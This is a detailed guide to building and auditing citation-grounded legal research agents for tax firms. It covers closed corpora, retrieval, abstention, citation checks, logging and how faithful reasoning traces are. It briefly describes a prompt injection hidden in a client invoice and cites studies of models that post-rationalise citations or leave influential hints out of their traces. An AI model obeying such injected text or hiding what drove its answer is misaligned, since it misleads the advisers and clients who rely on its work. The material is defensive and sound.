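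A closed index restricts only one tool, but many agents can also write and run programs, for example to calculate a relief. Such a program could fetch a web page even if the agent had no web search. Cutting the network connection of the environment where these programs run prevents this. It doesn't affect hosted search tools, which run on the provider's computers, because their searches never pass through the firm's firewall. The developer has to leave hosted web search out of the agent's tools, and Anthropic includes it by default in its Managed Agents service. OpenAI has a setting that turns off live web access, but the tool then searches stored web pages, which are still not the firm's corpus.

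The citation gate is software that extracts each citation from the finished draft, looks up the document's identifier and version in the index, and rejects the draft if any are missing. It should also confirm from the action log that the agent opened the document during this run, because a model can reproduce a section number from its training data without opening the source. The gate must also reject legal statements that have no citation. Otherwise, the agent could get a rejected draft through by deleting the citation and keeping the sentence. Checking whether the cited text supports the statement is a separate task. If the gate keeps rejecting the same outside document, the corpus owner should consider adding it.

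### What the model remembers

These layers control what the agent can open and cite. They don't remove what the model learned in training, so the agent can base an answer on law from its training data and still cite an approved source.

The small company with £80,000 of cloud costs in its 2024 accounting year saves £17,200 at the 86% rate in section 1044. A model trained on many older web pages could retrieve section 1044, cite it correctly and still write the earlier rate of 130% from its training data. The gate would pass the citation because the section is in the index and the agent did open it. A model that wrote 86% from its training data would give the right answer, but it might keep writing 86% after Parliament changed the rate and the firm updated its corpus.

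Indirect evidence suggests that models can answer many legal questions without using sources. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on legal developments from 2024 to 2026, some of them in tax. Without sources, the model answered 84% correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. With retrieved sources, it answered 90% to 92% correctly, a difference of only three or four questions, which could be chance. So for most of the questions, a correct answer was not evidence that the model had used what it retrieved.

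Citation quality varied much more than answer accuracy. When software searched first and the model drafted from the results, the cited pages fully supported about 75% of the statements with citations. When the same model used OpenAI's built-in web search, it still answered 90% of questions correctly, but the cited pages fully supported only 23% of such statements. The model could have answered from memory and attached a page afterwards, or read one page and cited another. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Another model judged whether the pages supported the statements. Yuan and Wang compared its labels with a person's on a sample of 65, and agreement fell below the level they had set in advance.

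Sources made almost no difference on bar exam questions, which mostly test how to apply settled rules. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, answered 55.2% of 594 questions correctly without sources, 55.9% with one web search service, and 54.4% with another.

A firm can test its agent by changing the corpus and seeing whether the answer changes. In a removal test, staff delete section 1044 from a test copy of the index, along with any guidance that quotes its rate, and ask about the £80,000 again. The agent should abstain. If it still gives £17,200, either the figure came from memory or staff overlooked a document that contains it, and the log should help them tell which.

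In an alteration test, staff change 86% to 83% throughout the test copy, so the answer should become £16,600. If the agent still answers £17,200 and cites section 1044, it has not relied on the text it cited. The false rate has to be plausible, because a model might reasonably question a deduction of 800%. If staff miss any instance of the original rate, they will be testing how the agent handles conflicting sources. An answer that uses 83% but warns that the rate looks wrong is a good result, since a reviewer would want the same warning about a real corpus.

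Both tests need many provisions and several runs of each, because the same prompt can produce different answers. They work best on questions where the model's memory is wrong, which staff can find by first asking it each question without tools. To make a remembered rate less likely to reach the client, the firm can also require the agent to copy the rate word for word from the stored text, have software check the copy, and calculate the relief from the copied figure.

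### Finding the right provision

The more tightly a firm restricts the agent, the more the answer depends on the search. Answering the question about the £80,000 requires at least four provisions: the rate in section 1044, the rule on cloud costs in section 1125, the definition of a small or medium-sized company in section 1119, and the regulations that fix the start of the 2024 scheme. Suppose the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then finds all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). To find all four 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 97.4% of the time.

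In practice, the misses are unlikely to be independent. The search could find all four as often as 90% of the time if the misses all fall on the same difficult questions, or as rarely as 60% if no two fall on the same question. An agent that missed the regulations might apply the 2024 scheme too early and calculate £12,000 instead of £17,200, in a draft that still has three sound citations.

How the firm divides its documents affects what the search can find. Search tools usually cut text into passages by length. One version of OpenAI's file search uses passages of 800 tokens (words or word fragments), each overlapping the next by 400, and Google's example sets a maximum of 200 tokens. Cutting by length can separate the rate in section 1044(8) from the conditions earlier in the section. It is better to load each section as its own document, with its heading and the notes on when it applies.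 If a section is too long, the software can split it between subsections and repeat the opening words in each piece.

When a search returns a section, it also needs to return the definitions that section uses. A search about cloud costs may not return the definition in section 1119, which is about company size and doesn't mention computing. The loading software can store a link from section 1044, which uses that definition, to section 1119 so that the search returns both. Each definition may refer to another, so the firm has to decide how many links to follow. Here, a second link leads from section 1119 to the European Commission recommendation it adopts.

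The software should also remove provisions for the wrong country or period before it ranks results. OpenAI lets developers filter results by labels attached to each file, and Google returns such labels with its citations. Liu and colleagues describe research systems that check jurisdiction and date before answering. They also describe a proposal for a fixed operation that the agent would call to retrieve the law as it stood on a chosen date.

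Within the remaining documents, software can search by keyword or by meaning. Keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it suits section numbers and defined terms. Meaning-based search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can match a client's "hosting bills" to a provision on cloud computing. Google describes its File Search as meaning-based, so a firm that uses it may need a separate keyword search.

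According to OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the company's tool runs both kinds of search and merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion, with weights the developer can change. This method usually scores each passage 1/(60 + rank) on each list and adds the two scores. A passage ranked fifth on both lists scores 1/65 + 1/65, or about 0.031. That puts it above a passage ranked first on one list and thirtieth on the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/90, or about 0.028.

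Firms should not drop keyword search just because it is older. *When Rules Learn* (2026) compared a standard keyword method, BM25, with several meaning-based models on a set of Chinese court cases. On average, BM25 had the highest recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Within the first 50 results, the recall of two models trained on legal text fell short of BM25's by 7.6% to 19.1%. The gap could differ for statutes, whose sections are much shorter than judgments.

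Another common technique is to rewrite the question in legal language before searching. In the LawCompass test, 75% of the top five passages were relevant when the search used only the rewritten question, slightly fewer than with the user's own words. Using both gave a small gain. These percentages don't measure whether the search missed a provision that the answer needed, which matters more here.

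After the first search, a second model can re-rank the results by comparing each passage with the question. The software then passes only the top results to the agent. The version of OpenAI's file search with 800-token passages passes on at most 20 by default, so the agent never receives a provision ranked twenty-first. The software can also require a minimum relevance score, but OpenAI warns that raising it may exclude useful passages. The firm should therefore select passages by relevance before sorting them by legal authority. Otherwise, loosely related statutes could displace the one HMRC page that answers the question.

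An agent can also recover from a poor first search by searching again. LawCompass splits each research task into three to five smaller ones and searches for each separately. In the L-MARS system, a model checks whether the evidence supports the facts and concerns the right jurisdiction and period, and whether it contains contradictions. If the evidence is insufficient, the model notes what is missing and the system searches again.

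On 100 bar exam questions, this loop reduced the share of statements with no citation to 13%, from 34% with a single search. A combined score for citation support rose from 0.13 to 0.25 out of 1, so most statements still lacked full support. Slightly rewording the same search may miss the same provision again. A second attempt is more likely to help if it uses another method, such as following cross-references.

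Published results are a weak guide to how a search tool will perform on a particular firm's questions. In *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, which introduces a rival test set, Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) argue that earlier legal test sets were narrow or contained labelling problems, so high scores on them may not carry over to real work. A firm can test a tool on its own past questions by listing the provisions a specialist relied on for each question and counting the questions for which the search returns all of them.

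### When the corpus does not settle the question

The agent should abstain if the approved sources don't settle the question, but instructing it to do so may not be enough. In *Grounding Gemini and making the model stay focused on the grounding docs*, a post on a Google forum, the developer lambdalove asked how to make the model decline consistently when the supplied documents lacked the answer. The developer also found that the same prompt sometimes produced a citation and sometimes didn't. This is one person's experience, and Yuan and Wang did not test abstention directly. But 34% of the statements from their single-search system had no citation, which suggests that a model may keep writing when it has no source to cite.

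The output format should therefore give the agent a way to abstain. In one of Google's file search examples, the developer asks for the minimum hourly wage in Tokyo, using a fixed format with fields for an amount and a currency. If the documents did not give the wage, the model would have no field for saying so. A research agent's format could have a field for whether the sources settle the point, followed by fields for the searches it tried, the closest authority it found and what is missing. The agent should also be able to abstain on part of a question, because the sources may settle the rate of relief but not whether the company counts as small.

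The software also needs a rule for what to do when it runs out of searches. The L-MARS loop stops when the judging step rates the evidence sufficient or the system reaches its search limit, and Yuan and Wang describe the system as writing an answer in either case. In professional work, the system should decline to answer if it reaches the limit without sufficient evidence.

A firm has to count needless refusals as well as wrong answers, because an agent that refused every question would never give a wrong answer. Suppose the firm tests two agents on 100 questions. The corpus contains enough to answer 70 of them, and staff have removed a provision needed to answer each of the other 30.

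| Result | Agent that never abstains | Agent that can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63 | 53 |
| Wrong or unsupported answers | 37 | 6 |
| Correct abstentions | 0 | 27 |
| Needless refusals | 0 | 14 |

A score based only on correct answers would favour the first agent. The second abstains on 14 of the 70 questions it could have answered, or 20%, but gives 31 fewer wrong or unsupported answers. Staff must research the 41 questions on which it abstains. If each abstention costs the firm one fixed amount and each wrong answer another, the second agent is cheaper when a wrong answer costs more than 41/31, or about 1.3, times as much as an abstention. In tax advice it usually will, since a wrong answer can lead to penalties or a claim against the firm. Needless abstentions still matter, because staff who get too many may turn to a public chatbot instead.

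### Client documents are evidence of facts

The agent also has to read documents that nobody has approved as authority, such as the client's contracts, invoices and emails. A model receives these in the same input as its instructions, so a sentence in a client's document can act as an instruction. An invoice might contain an instruction for AI systems to treat the whole amount as qualifying R&D, perhaps in white type that a person would not see. This is called prompt injection. An ordinary email that says "please ignore the earlier figures" could unintentionally have a similar effect.

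The agent must treat client documents as evidence of facts, never as legal authority or commands. An invoice can show that the company paid £80,000 for hosting, but not that hosting qualifies for relief. A letter from the client's previous adviser shows what the adviser told the client, but the agent still has to find the law in the corpus. An IRS ruling issued to the client can be authority for that client, but only after the corpus owner has checked it and added it to the corpus as authority.

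The firm can enforce much of this in software. It can keep client documents in a separate collection, label every passage from them and have the citation gate reject any legal statement that cites one. LawCompass lists uploaded documents alongside statutes as citable sources, although with their own tags, so a similar system would need this extra rule. Telling the model to ignore commands in client documents may help, but that is only another prompt instruction. The surrounding software should therefore prevent anything the agent reads in a client's file from adding a tool, widening the search, changing the corpus or sending information outside the firm.

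## Requiring citations and checking that they support the text

The citation gate should stop citations to sources that don't exist, but it doesn't compare the draft with the cited documents. It therefore easily passes misgrounded citations, which are citations to real sources that don't support the statement. Finding them requires reading the sources.

Commercial legal research tools also search closed collections, so their error rates give some idea of how often citations fail to support the text. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Between 17% and 33% of the answers, depending on the product, contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. These figures combine errors of law with citations that don't support the claim, and the products have probably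 changed since.

### What a usable citation contains

A usable citation leads the reviewer directly to the words that support a statement. "Corporation Tax Act 2009" is too broad because the Act has more than a thousand sections. The table shows a citation for the rate of relief on the small company's £80,000 of cloud costs in its 2024 accounting year.

| Part | Entry | Use to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
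| Statement | The extra deduction is 86% of the qualifying cost | Shows exactly what the citation has to support |
| Pinpoint reference | Corporation Tax Act 2009, section 1044(8) | Identifies the provision |
| Version date | Text in force on 1 January 2024 | Rules out the four earlier rates |
| Supporting words | The sentence that sets the rate, copied from the stored text | Allows a direct comparison |
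| Link | Identifier and checksum of the firm's copy | Opens the text the agent read |

The link should lead to the firm's copy because web pages can disappear. When Yuan and Wang had a person recheck a sample of L-MARS's citations, 15 of the 20 web addresses that the checking software had reached earlier no longer opened.

Software should also write the reference, because models often make mistakes in legal citation formats. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dahl in which models given the rules of the Bluebook, the standard US citation guide, reached only 77% accuracy. If the model supplies just the identifier of a stored provision, the software can fill in the section number and date from the corpus record.

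Each statement should also be narrow enough for its citation to support fully. For example, the statement "The company can deduct an extra 86% of its cloud costs" depends on section 1044 and on the rules on cloud computing and company size, so a citation to section 1044 alone would support only part of it. The agent should either split the sentence or cite all three sources, quoting the supporting words from each.

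### Three ways to produce citations

| Method | What it makes impossible | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the citation in its text | Nothing | Fabricated sources and quotations, wrong versions, misgrounded and missing citations |
| Software attaches the citation to a passage in the model's input | Citations to documents outside the input; altered words in the copied quotation | Misgrounded and missing citations; an outdated passage, if the firm supplied one |
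| A second step adds the citation after drafting | Citations to documents outside the corpus, if software supplies the references | Statements from memory, misgrounded citations, contrary authority that nobody looked for |

A model that writes its own citations generates them like any other text, so it can invent sources. Web search makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now superseded. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses failed to open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. These addresses probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real. The rate was higher for the two agents that researched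 over many steps (10.7%) than for the eight models that ran a simple search (4.8%). Google's agent accounts for most of that gap, since the rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a typical service in which software attaches the citations. The developer supplies documents, the software divides them into sentences, and the model marks which sentences support each part of its answer. The software then copies those sentences from the documents and records their positions, so the quotations reach the reader without the model retyping them. The developer Simon Willison traces this idea to Matt Yeung, who called it "deterministic quoting".

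Anthropic guarantees that these citations point to a valid place in the supplied documents, but not that the cited sentence supports the statement or that every statement has a citation. Developers who use the service to extract several values from a document have to check that each value has a citation.

Some of the service's details matter to a tax firm:

- A citation to a PDF gives page numbers, and one to plain text gives character positions. To get section numbers, the firm can supply the statute in blocks, one for each subsection, and convert the block number into a pinpoint reference.
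- The model receives a document's title and background notes but cannot cite them. A start date stored only in the notes could shape the answer and never appear as support for it.
- Developers must turn citations on for every document in a request or for none. A client's invoice then becomes as citable as the statute, and the gate has to tell them apart.
- Anthropic's Managed Agents service does not support the feature.

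Citations added after drafting have the opposite weakness, because the model may write the whole draft from memory and then look for passages that agree with it. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) still recommend this method for high-stakes work because it finds more of the sources an answer should cite. On one set of questions, it supplied 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for a method that cited while drafting.

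Their evidence is mixed, though. On a set of claims for fact-checking, citing while drafting scored 94% for correctness, compared with 75% for the other approach, but it supplied only 27% of the expected citations, compared with 74%. The 94% and 27% scores are hard to reconcile because the paper defines correctness partly by how many expected citations the system finds. Nearly all the methods ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Human graders found fabricated or unexpected citations in about 40% of responses with both approaches.

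The recommendation works poorly for tax research. If a draft gave the deduction as 130%, an agent searching for support could cite HMRC's outdated manual page and have no reason to check section 1044. The second step is more useful as a search for text that contradicts the draft.

### Citations that fit a statement but did not produce it

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also affected what the model wrote. A model that answers from memory and then finds a matching document is post-rationalising. On this view, citations added after drafting are unfaithful by design because they cannot reflect how the model reached its answer.

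Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations written with the answer had the same problem, using Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from supplied documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone added no information, so a citation to the altered document suggested that the model was matching words. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the researchers had picked the document at random, 57% when the model had earlier rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited the document for something else.

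The paper's abstract gives the result as up to 57% of citations, which is easy to misread. The figure is the share of doctored documents that one model cited in an artificial test, so it is weak evidence of how many of an agent's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may also have some reason to cite a document that already discusses the subject.

For the adviser's current client, correctness matters more than faithfulness. A reviewer who opens section 1044 and finds 86% has support for the figure, wherever the model got it. Faithfulness matters once the rate changes, and the alteration test can check for it, which a reviewer can't do by inspecting the citation.

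### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | Done by | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists in the corpus | Database lookup | Fabricated source | Anything about the content |
| The quotation matches character for character | Text comparison | Fabricated or altered quotation | A true quotation that doesn't support the statement |
| The provision applied on the relevant date | Comparison with the corpus record | Citation to superseded or future law | A wrong date in the record |
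| The passage supports the statement | A second model | Many misgrounded citations | Misgrounded citations on the right topic |
| A person reads the passage in context | A qualified reviewer | Remaining misgrounded citations; some missing exceptions | Law that neither the agent nor the reviewer looked for |

The first three checks use almost no resources and give the same result each time, so the software should run them on every citation and reject the draft if any check fails. The model should not decide whether to correct a failure. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, the share of dead addresses in their answers fell from between 5% and 16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses still failed.

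The reliability of an existence check depends on the collection it searches. If a document is missing from a closed corpus, the firm hasn't approved it, which is enough to reject the citation. The document may still be genuine, though, which matters when staff check a letter from a client's previous adviser. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) shows that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how much law the reference database covers. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for fabricated academic references, flagging a reference whenever any one database lacked it misidentified 73% of the genuine ones as fabricated. Relying on a consensus of the databases reduced this to 5%.

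When the software compares a quotation with its source, it has to ignore harmless differences such as line breaks and curly quotation marks. It should require a full sentence, because "86%" on its own would match in many places. Even an exact sentence can mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies or contradicts it.

The date check catches errors that pass every other automated test. For example, an old version of section 1044 exists, contains the words "130%" and supports the statement that the deduction is 130%. Only the "Applies to" field shows that this version is wrong for a client whose costs fell in 2024. For case law, the check needs the links between decisions that the corpus owner maintains, so that it can detect overruled decisions. One of the LexisNexis answers that Magesh and colleagues examined applied the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real decision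 that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

For the fourth check, the software has a second model rate how fully the cited passage supports the statement. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) uses three labels: full, partial and no support. A firm should treat partial support as a failure, since the unsupported part may be the rate or the condition that decides the case. The second model should be given only the statement and the cited passage, because with the other search results it might accept a statement that a different document supports. Using a model from a different supplier reduces the chance that the drafter and the checker make the same mistake.

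### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well a draft's citations do:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement.

Suppose a draft makes 12 legal statements. Ten have one citation each, and eight of those citations support their statement. Recall is 8/12, or 67%, and precision is 8/10, or 80%. Of the other four statements, two have no citation and two have misgrounded citations.

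A firm needs to measure both precision and recall because either one is easy to raise without improving the draft. If the agent deleted its two misgrounded citations, precision would rise to 100%, but the same four statements would still lack support and recall would stay at 67%.

Definitions also vary, so a supplier's score means little unless you know how it was calculated. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, instructs its judging model to give zero for recall to a statement that needs a citation and has none, as in the example. For precision, the source only has to support some of the statement's key points, so a citation that supported the rate but not the condition could count as a success. Yuan and Wang's stricter version counts partial support as a failure in both measures.

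Both measures can reach 100% while the advice is wrong. Suppose the company spent £20,000 of its £80,000 on hosting for indirect activities of the type that the Corporation Tax Act excludes. The draft correctly states the rate, the rule that cloud costs can qualify, the company's size and the period, with a sound citation for each. But it never mentions the exclusion, so it concludes that the company saves £17,200 instead of £12,900. Checking the citations would not reveal the £4,300 error, because the draft contains no statement about the exclusion to check. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) similarly warns that a model may cite valid authority and still misapply precedent or leave out authority on the other side.

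One remedy is to search for exceptions as a separate step. The software can list every provision in the corpus that refers to a section the draft cites, and require the agent to explain why each one does or doesn't apply. A statement that no exception applies is hard to cite because there may be no passage that says so. *GANDR* (2026), a paper on auditing legal answers claim by claim, lists such negative claims as a case its labels do not yet handle well. The agent can instead cite the exceptions it considered and refer to the searches in the action log.

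### The L-MARS audit

L-MARS shows how these measures perform in a working legal agent. Yuan and Wang let the agent search up to three times for each of 100 bar exam questions. An OpenAI model wrote the answers, which they split into about 600 statements, and a Google model compared each statement with its cited page. They also tried a repair step that looked for a replacement whenever a cited page would not open.

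| Result | One search | Search loop | Loop with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement fully supported (recall) | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Partly supported | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Not supported by the cited page | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
| Cited page unreachable | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| No citation | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| Precision | 16.5% | 27.3% | 37.0% |

The loop more than doubled the share of supported statements, mostly by adding citations to statements that would otherwise have had none. But more than half of all statements had a citation to a page that did not support them. A reader who checked only that citations were present would have thought the loop's answers were much better sourced than they were.

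The repair step raised precision by ten points but did not change recall. When it could not find a replacement page, it removed the citation, so the share of uncited statements nearly tripled. Yuan and Wang report that the step fixed dead links but did not make the answers better supported overall.

These levels of support are low partly because the model was told to combine the retrieved sources with its own legal knowledge, which encourages statements that no retrieved page supports. L-MARS did much better on the questions about recent legal changes. An agent confined to an approved corpus should do better than L-MARS did on the bar exam, but the firm using it would have to measure that.

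### Citation accuracy in research agents

Studies of general research agents also find citations that look right but don't support the text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC, 2026) tested 14 models on questions that required web research. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the statement only 39% to 77% of the time. The study's software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may have lowered these scores. Even so, a reviewer who sees that a link leads to a page on the right topic learns little about whether the statement is correct.

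Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload. Longer research may also have led the models to make more detailed statements, which are harder to support. It would be safer for a firm to have its agent research each part of a question separately, with only the relevant provisions in the model's input. The firm should not limit the agent to two searches, since the question about the £80,000 alone needs at least four provisions.

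Some errors arise when an agent passes information from one step to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-source systems in which separate model roles search, take notes and write the report. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. The system with the lowest score ran on a much smaller model and repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources.

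In the best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, excerpts copied from a single document contained errors 3.8% of the time, while notes that combined several documents contained errors in 70.8% of sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the notes with the excerpts. On a larger set of 50 questions, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Adding an instruction not to use information without a citation produced a similar gain in recall. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance may explain some of the improvement in recall. But the change is easy to make, and in tax work a summary of section 1044 can easily omit the condition that decides the case, so the step that writes the draft should receive the statutory text.

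### How often automated checkers are wrong

If a checker accepts a citation that doesn't support the text, and the citation is then marked as verified in the workpaper, the reviewer may look at it less carefully than if there had been no check.

Published error rates vary widely, largely depending on how difficult the citations are to check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on a hard case: real legal authorities that discuss the right topic but don't support the point they are cited for. Leading models accepted 40% to 63% of them. Most of the errors that remain with an approved corpus are of this type, because searches return real documents on the right subject.

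Checkers can do much better on other material. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator identified 46 unsupported claims, of which Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. The two models wrongly flagged only three to five of the 55 claims that this annotator accepted. A second annotator accepted more claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of those.

In other tests the checker was too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared a checker with researchers instructed to accept a claim only if the sources supported every part of it. The checker and the researchers agreed on 69% of claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the checker accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Hirsch and colleagues' own checker, which also sorts errors by type, matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

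Human annotators also disagree, which limits how well any checker can score. In the *GANDR* study, two law-trained annotators gave the same label to 88.5% of 148 statements. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.85. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a model judged whether citations in Chinese legal reports existed, matched their source and applied to the point being made, and its kappa with an expert was 0.82. The L-MARS checker's kappa with a human annotator was only 0.46, or 0.52 after excluding citations that either had found unreachable. Yuan and Wang therefore ask readers to trust their comparisons between systems more than the individual labels.

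A checker's effect on a file depends on how many citations were wrong to begin with. Suppose 20 of 100 citations are misgrounded, and the checker misses half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 18 citations, ten of them correctly. Of the 82 it passes, ten (12%) are still misgrounded. If only two of the 100 had been misgrounded, the checker would flag about 11 citations to find one real error, and staff might soon stop taking its flags seriously. *HALLMARK* reports the same effect for fabricated references: if 2% were fabricated, only about one in six flags from the best independent checker would be correct.

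Letting the agent retry rejected citations makes missed errors more likely. Suppose the agent responds to each rejection by citing another passage that also fails to support the statement. If the checker accepts half of such citations, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one within three attempts is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, because each attempt gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. The firm should limit the number of attempts, log each one and send the statement to a person when the agent reaches the limit.

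A firm can test its citation checker by planting errors. Staff take citations they know are sound, replace the passage with a neighbouring subsection or change a condition in the statement, and count how many of these errors the checker catches. They should also include unaltered citations to count false alarms. Staff can then record in the workpaper that a named model classified the passage as supporting the statement, and use "verified" only for citations that a person has read.

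## Logging what the agent did and the reasons it gave

If a reviewer asks how the agent reached its conclusion, the firm may have three records to show, and people often call all of them "the reasoning". The action log lists the agent's searches, documents and tool calls. The reasoning trace is text the model produces before its answer. The stated rationale is the explanation the agent writes for the reader.

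| Record | Written by | Evidence of | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software around the model | What the agent searched for, received and opened, and when | Whether the agent used what it opened |
| Reasoning trace | The model, before its answer | Steps the model wrote out, including some it abandoned | Everything that affected the answer |
| Stated rationale | The model, as part of its answer | The argument the reviewer has to assess | How the model reached the answer |

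For the small company with £80,000 of cloud costs, the log might show that the agent opened section 1044 of the Corporation Tax Act 2009. The trace might contain a calculation at the old rate of 130%, followed by a correction. The stated rationale would cite section 1044 and give the calculation as 86% of £80,000.

The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility has warned that relying on a system with opaque logic may be unreasonable. *Opacity, Not Billing, Is the Real AI Risk Under Circular 230* (O'Bannon, 2026) points out that most general-purpose AI systems don't reliably show the authority behind an answer. The log and the rationale can show that authority. The trace is less dependable, and many firms never receive all of it.

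### Full traces and summaries

According to their developer documentation in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave developers summaries of the trace instead of the full text for many reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight models, which a firm can run on its own computers, produce the full trace. Providers change what they provide from one model to the next, so a firm should check the documentation for the exact model it uses and record whether each stored trace is full, summarised or missing.

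A summary may leave out the step that contained the error. It also gives the customer less to check than the provider has. OpenAI, for example, monitors the full traces of its GPT-6 Astra model when its own staff use it, which a reviewer with only a summary can't do.

### A log layout

Some details stay the same throughout a run, and the software can record them once at the start:

- **Run:** 17 September 2026, client file 3381, started by J. Moss
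- **Model and version:** the supplier's name for the model, with its dated version
- **Prompt version:** research prompt 14
- **Corpus version:** UK corporation tax, 15 September 2026

It then adds an entry for each event. This shortened sample concerns the £80,000.

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Query | "extra deduction small company R&D year from January 2024" |
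| 2 | 10:02:12 | Documents returned | Section 1044; section 1119; HMRC's CFM95810 |
| 3 | 10:02:20 | Passage opened | Section 1044(8), text in force on 1 January 2024, with checksum |
| 4 | 10:02:41 | Query | "cloud computing qualifying cost start date" |
| 5 | 10:02:42 | Documents returned | Section 1125; HMRC's CIRD135000 |
| 6 | 10:02:50 | Passage opened | Section 1125, with its "Applies to" entry |
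| 7 | 10:03:15 | Query | "start date 2024 R&D scheme" |
| 8 | 10:03:16 | Documents returned | Appointed Day Regulations 2024 |
| 9 | 10:03:22 | Passage opened | Appointed Day Regulations 2024, with checksum |
| 10 | 10:04:02 | Output | Draft 1: tax saving of £17,200, assuming the company is small |
| 11 | 11:30:27 | Human edit | J. Moss changed "will save" to "should save" |

The log shows that the search returned section 1119, which defines a small company, but the agent never opened it and assumed that the company was small. The draft alone would not show this. With the log, the reviewer knows to check the company's size.

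The stored log needs the full text behind each line: the complete prompt, every passage as the model received it, and the whole draft. It should also include searches that found nothing and requests the software refused. When a person edits the text, the software should store the wording before and after, with the editor's name. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the agent or the adviser introduced a mistake.

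The log should include the dated model version because providers often offer a general name that points to whichever version is newest. If the log holds only the general name, the firm may not know which model produced the draft. The agent should not be able to write to the log or change it. Only a small part of the logged material belongs in the workpaper, which can refer to the log by its run number.

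### What a rerun can reproduce

A reviewer who doubts the £17,200 might give the agent the same question again. Parts of the run should repeat exactly. If the firm has kept the old corpus and search software, a keyword search for the same words will return the same documents, and calculating 25% of £68,800 will again give £17,200.

The model's text may differ between runs because the software usually picks each word or word fragment partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely option, but some providers don't let developers change the setting on reasoning models.

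Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee an identical draft. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together and may add the same numbers in a different order when they are busier. If two fragments are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the draft may then change too. If each fragment independently had a 99.9% chance of matching the original, a draft of 1,000 fragments would match in full only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

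A rerun shows how the agent tends to behave. If 17 of 20 reruns give £17,200 and three give £12,000, the reviewer learns that the agent sometimes applies the 2024 scheme too early. To find out what happened on 17 September, the reviewer needs the stored outputs. The firm can also keep the recorded search results fixed and rerun only the drafting step. If the answers still vary, the search isn't causing that variation. Once the provider withdraws the model, the firm can't do either kind of rerun and has only the log.

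### How well traces reflect what drives the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning trace includes what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a complete trace would mention the hint. In these cases, the hint appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a long trace is complete.

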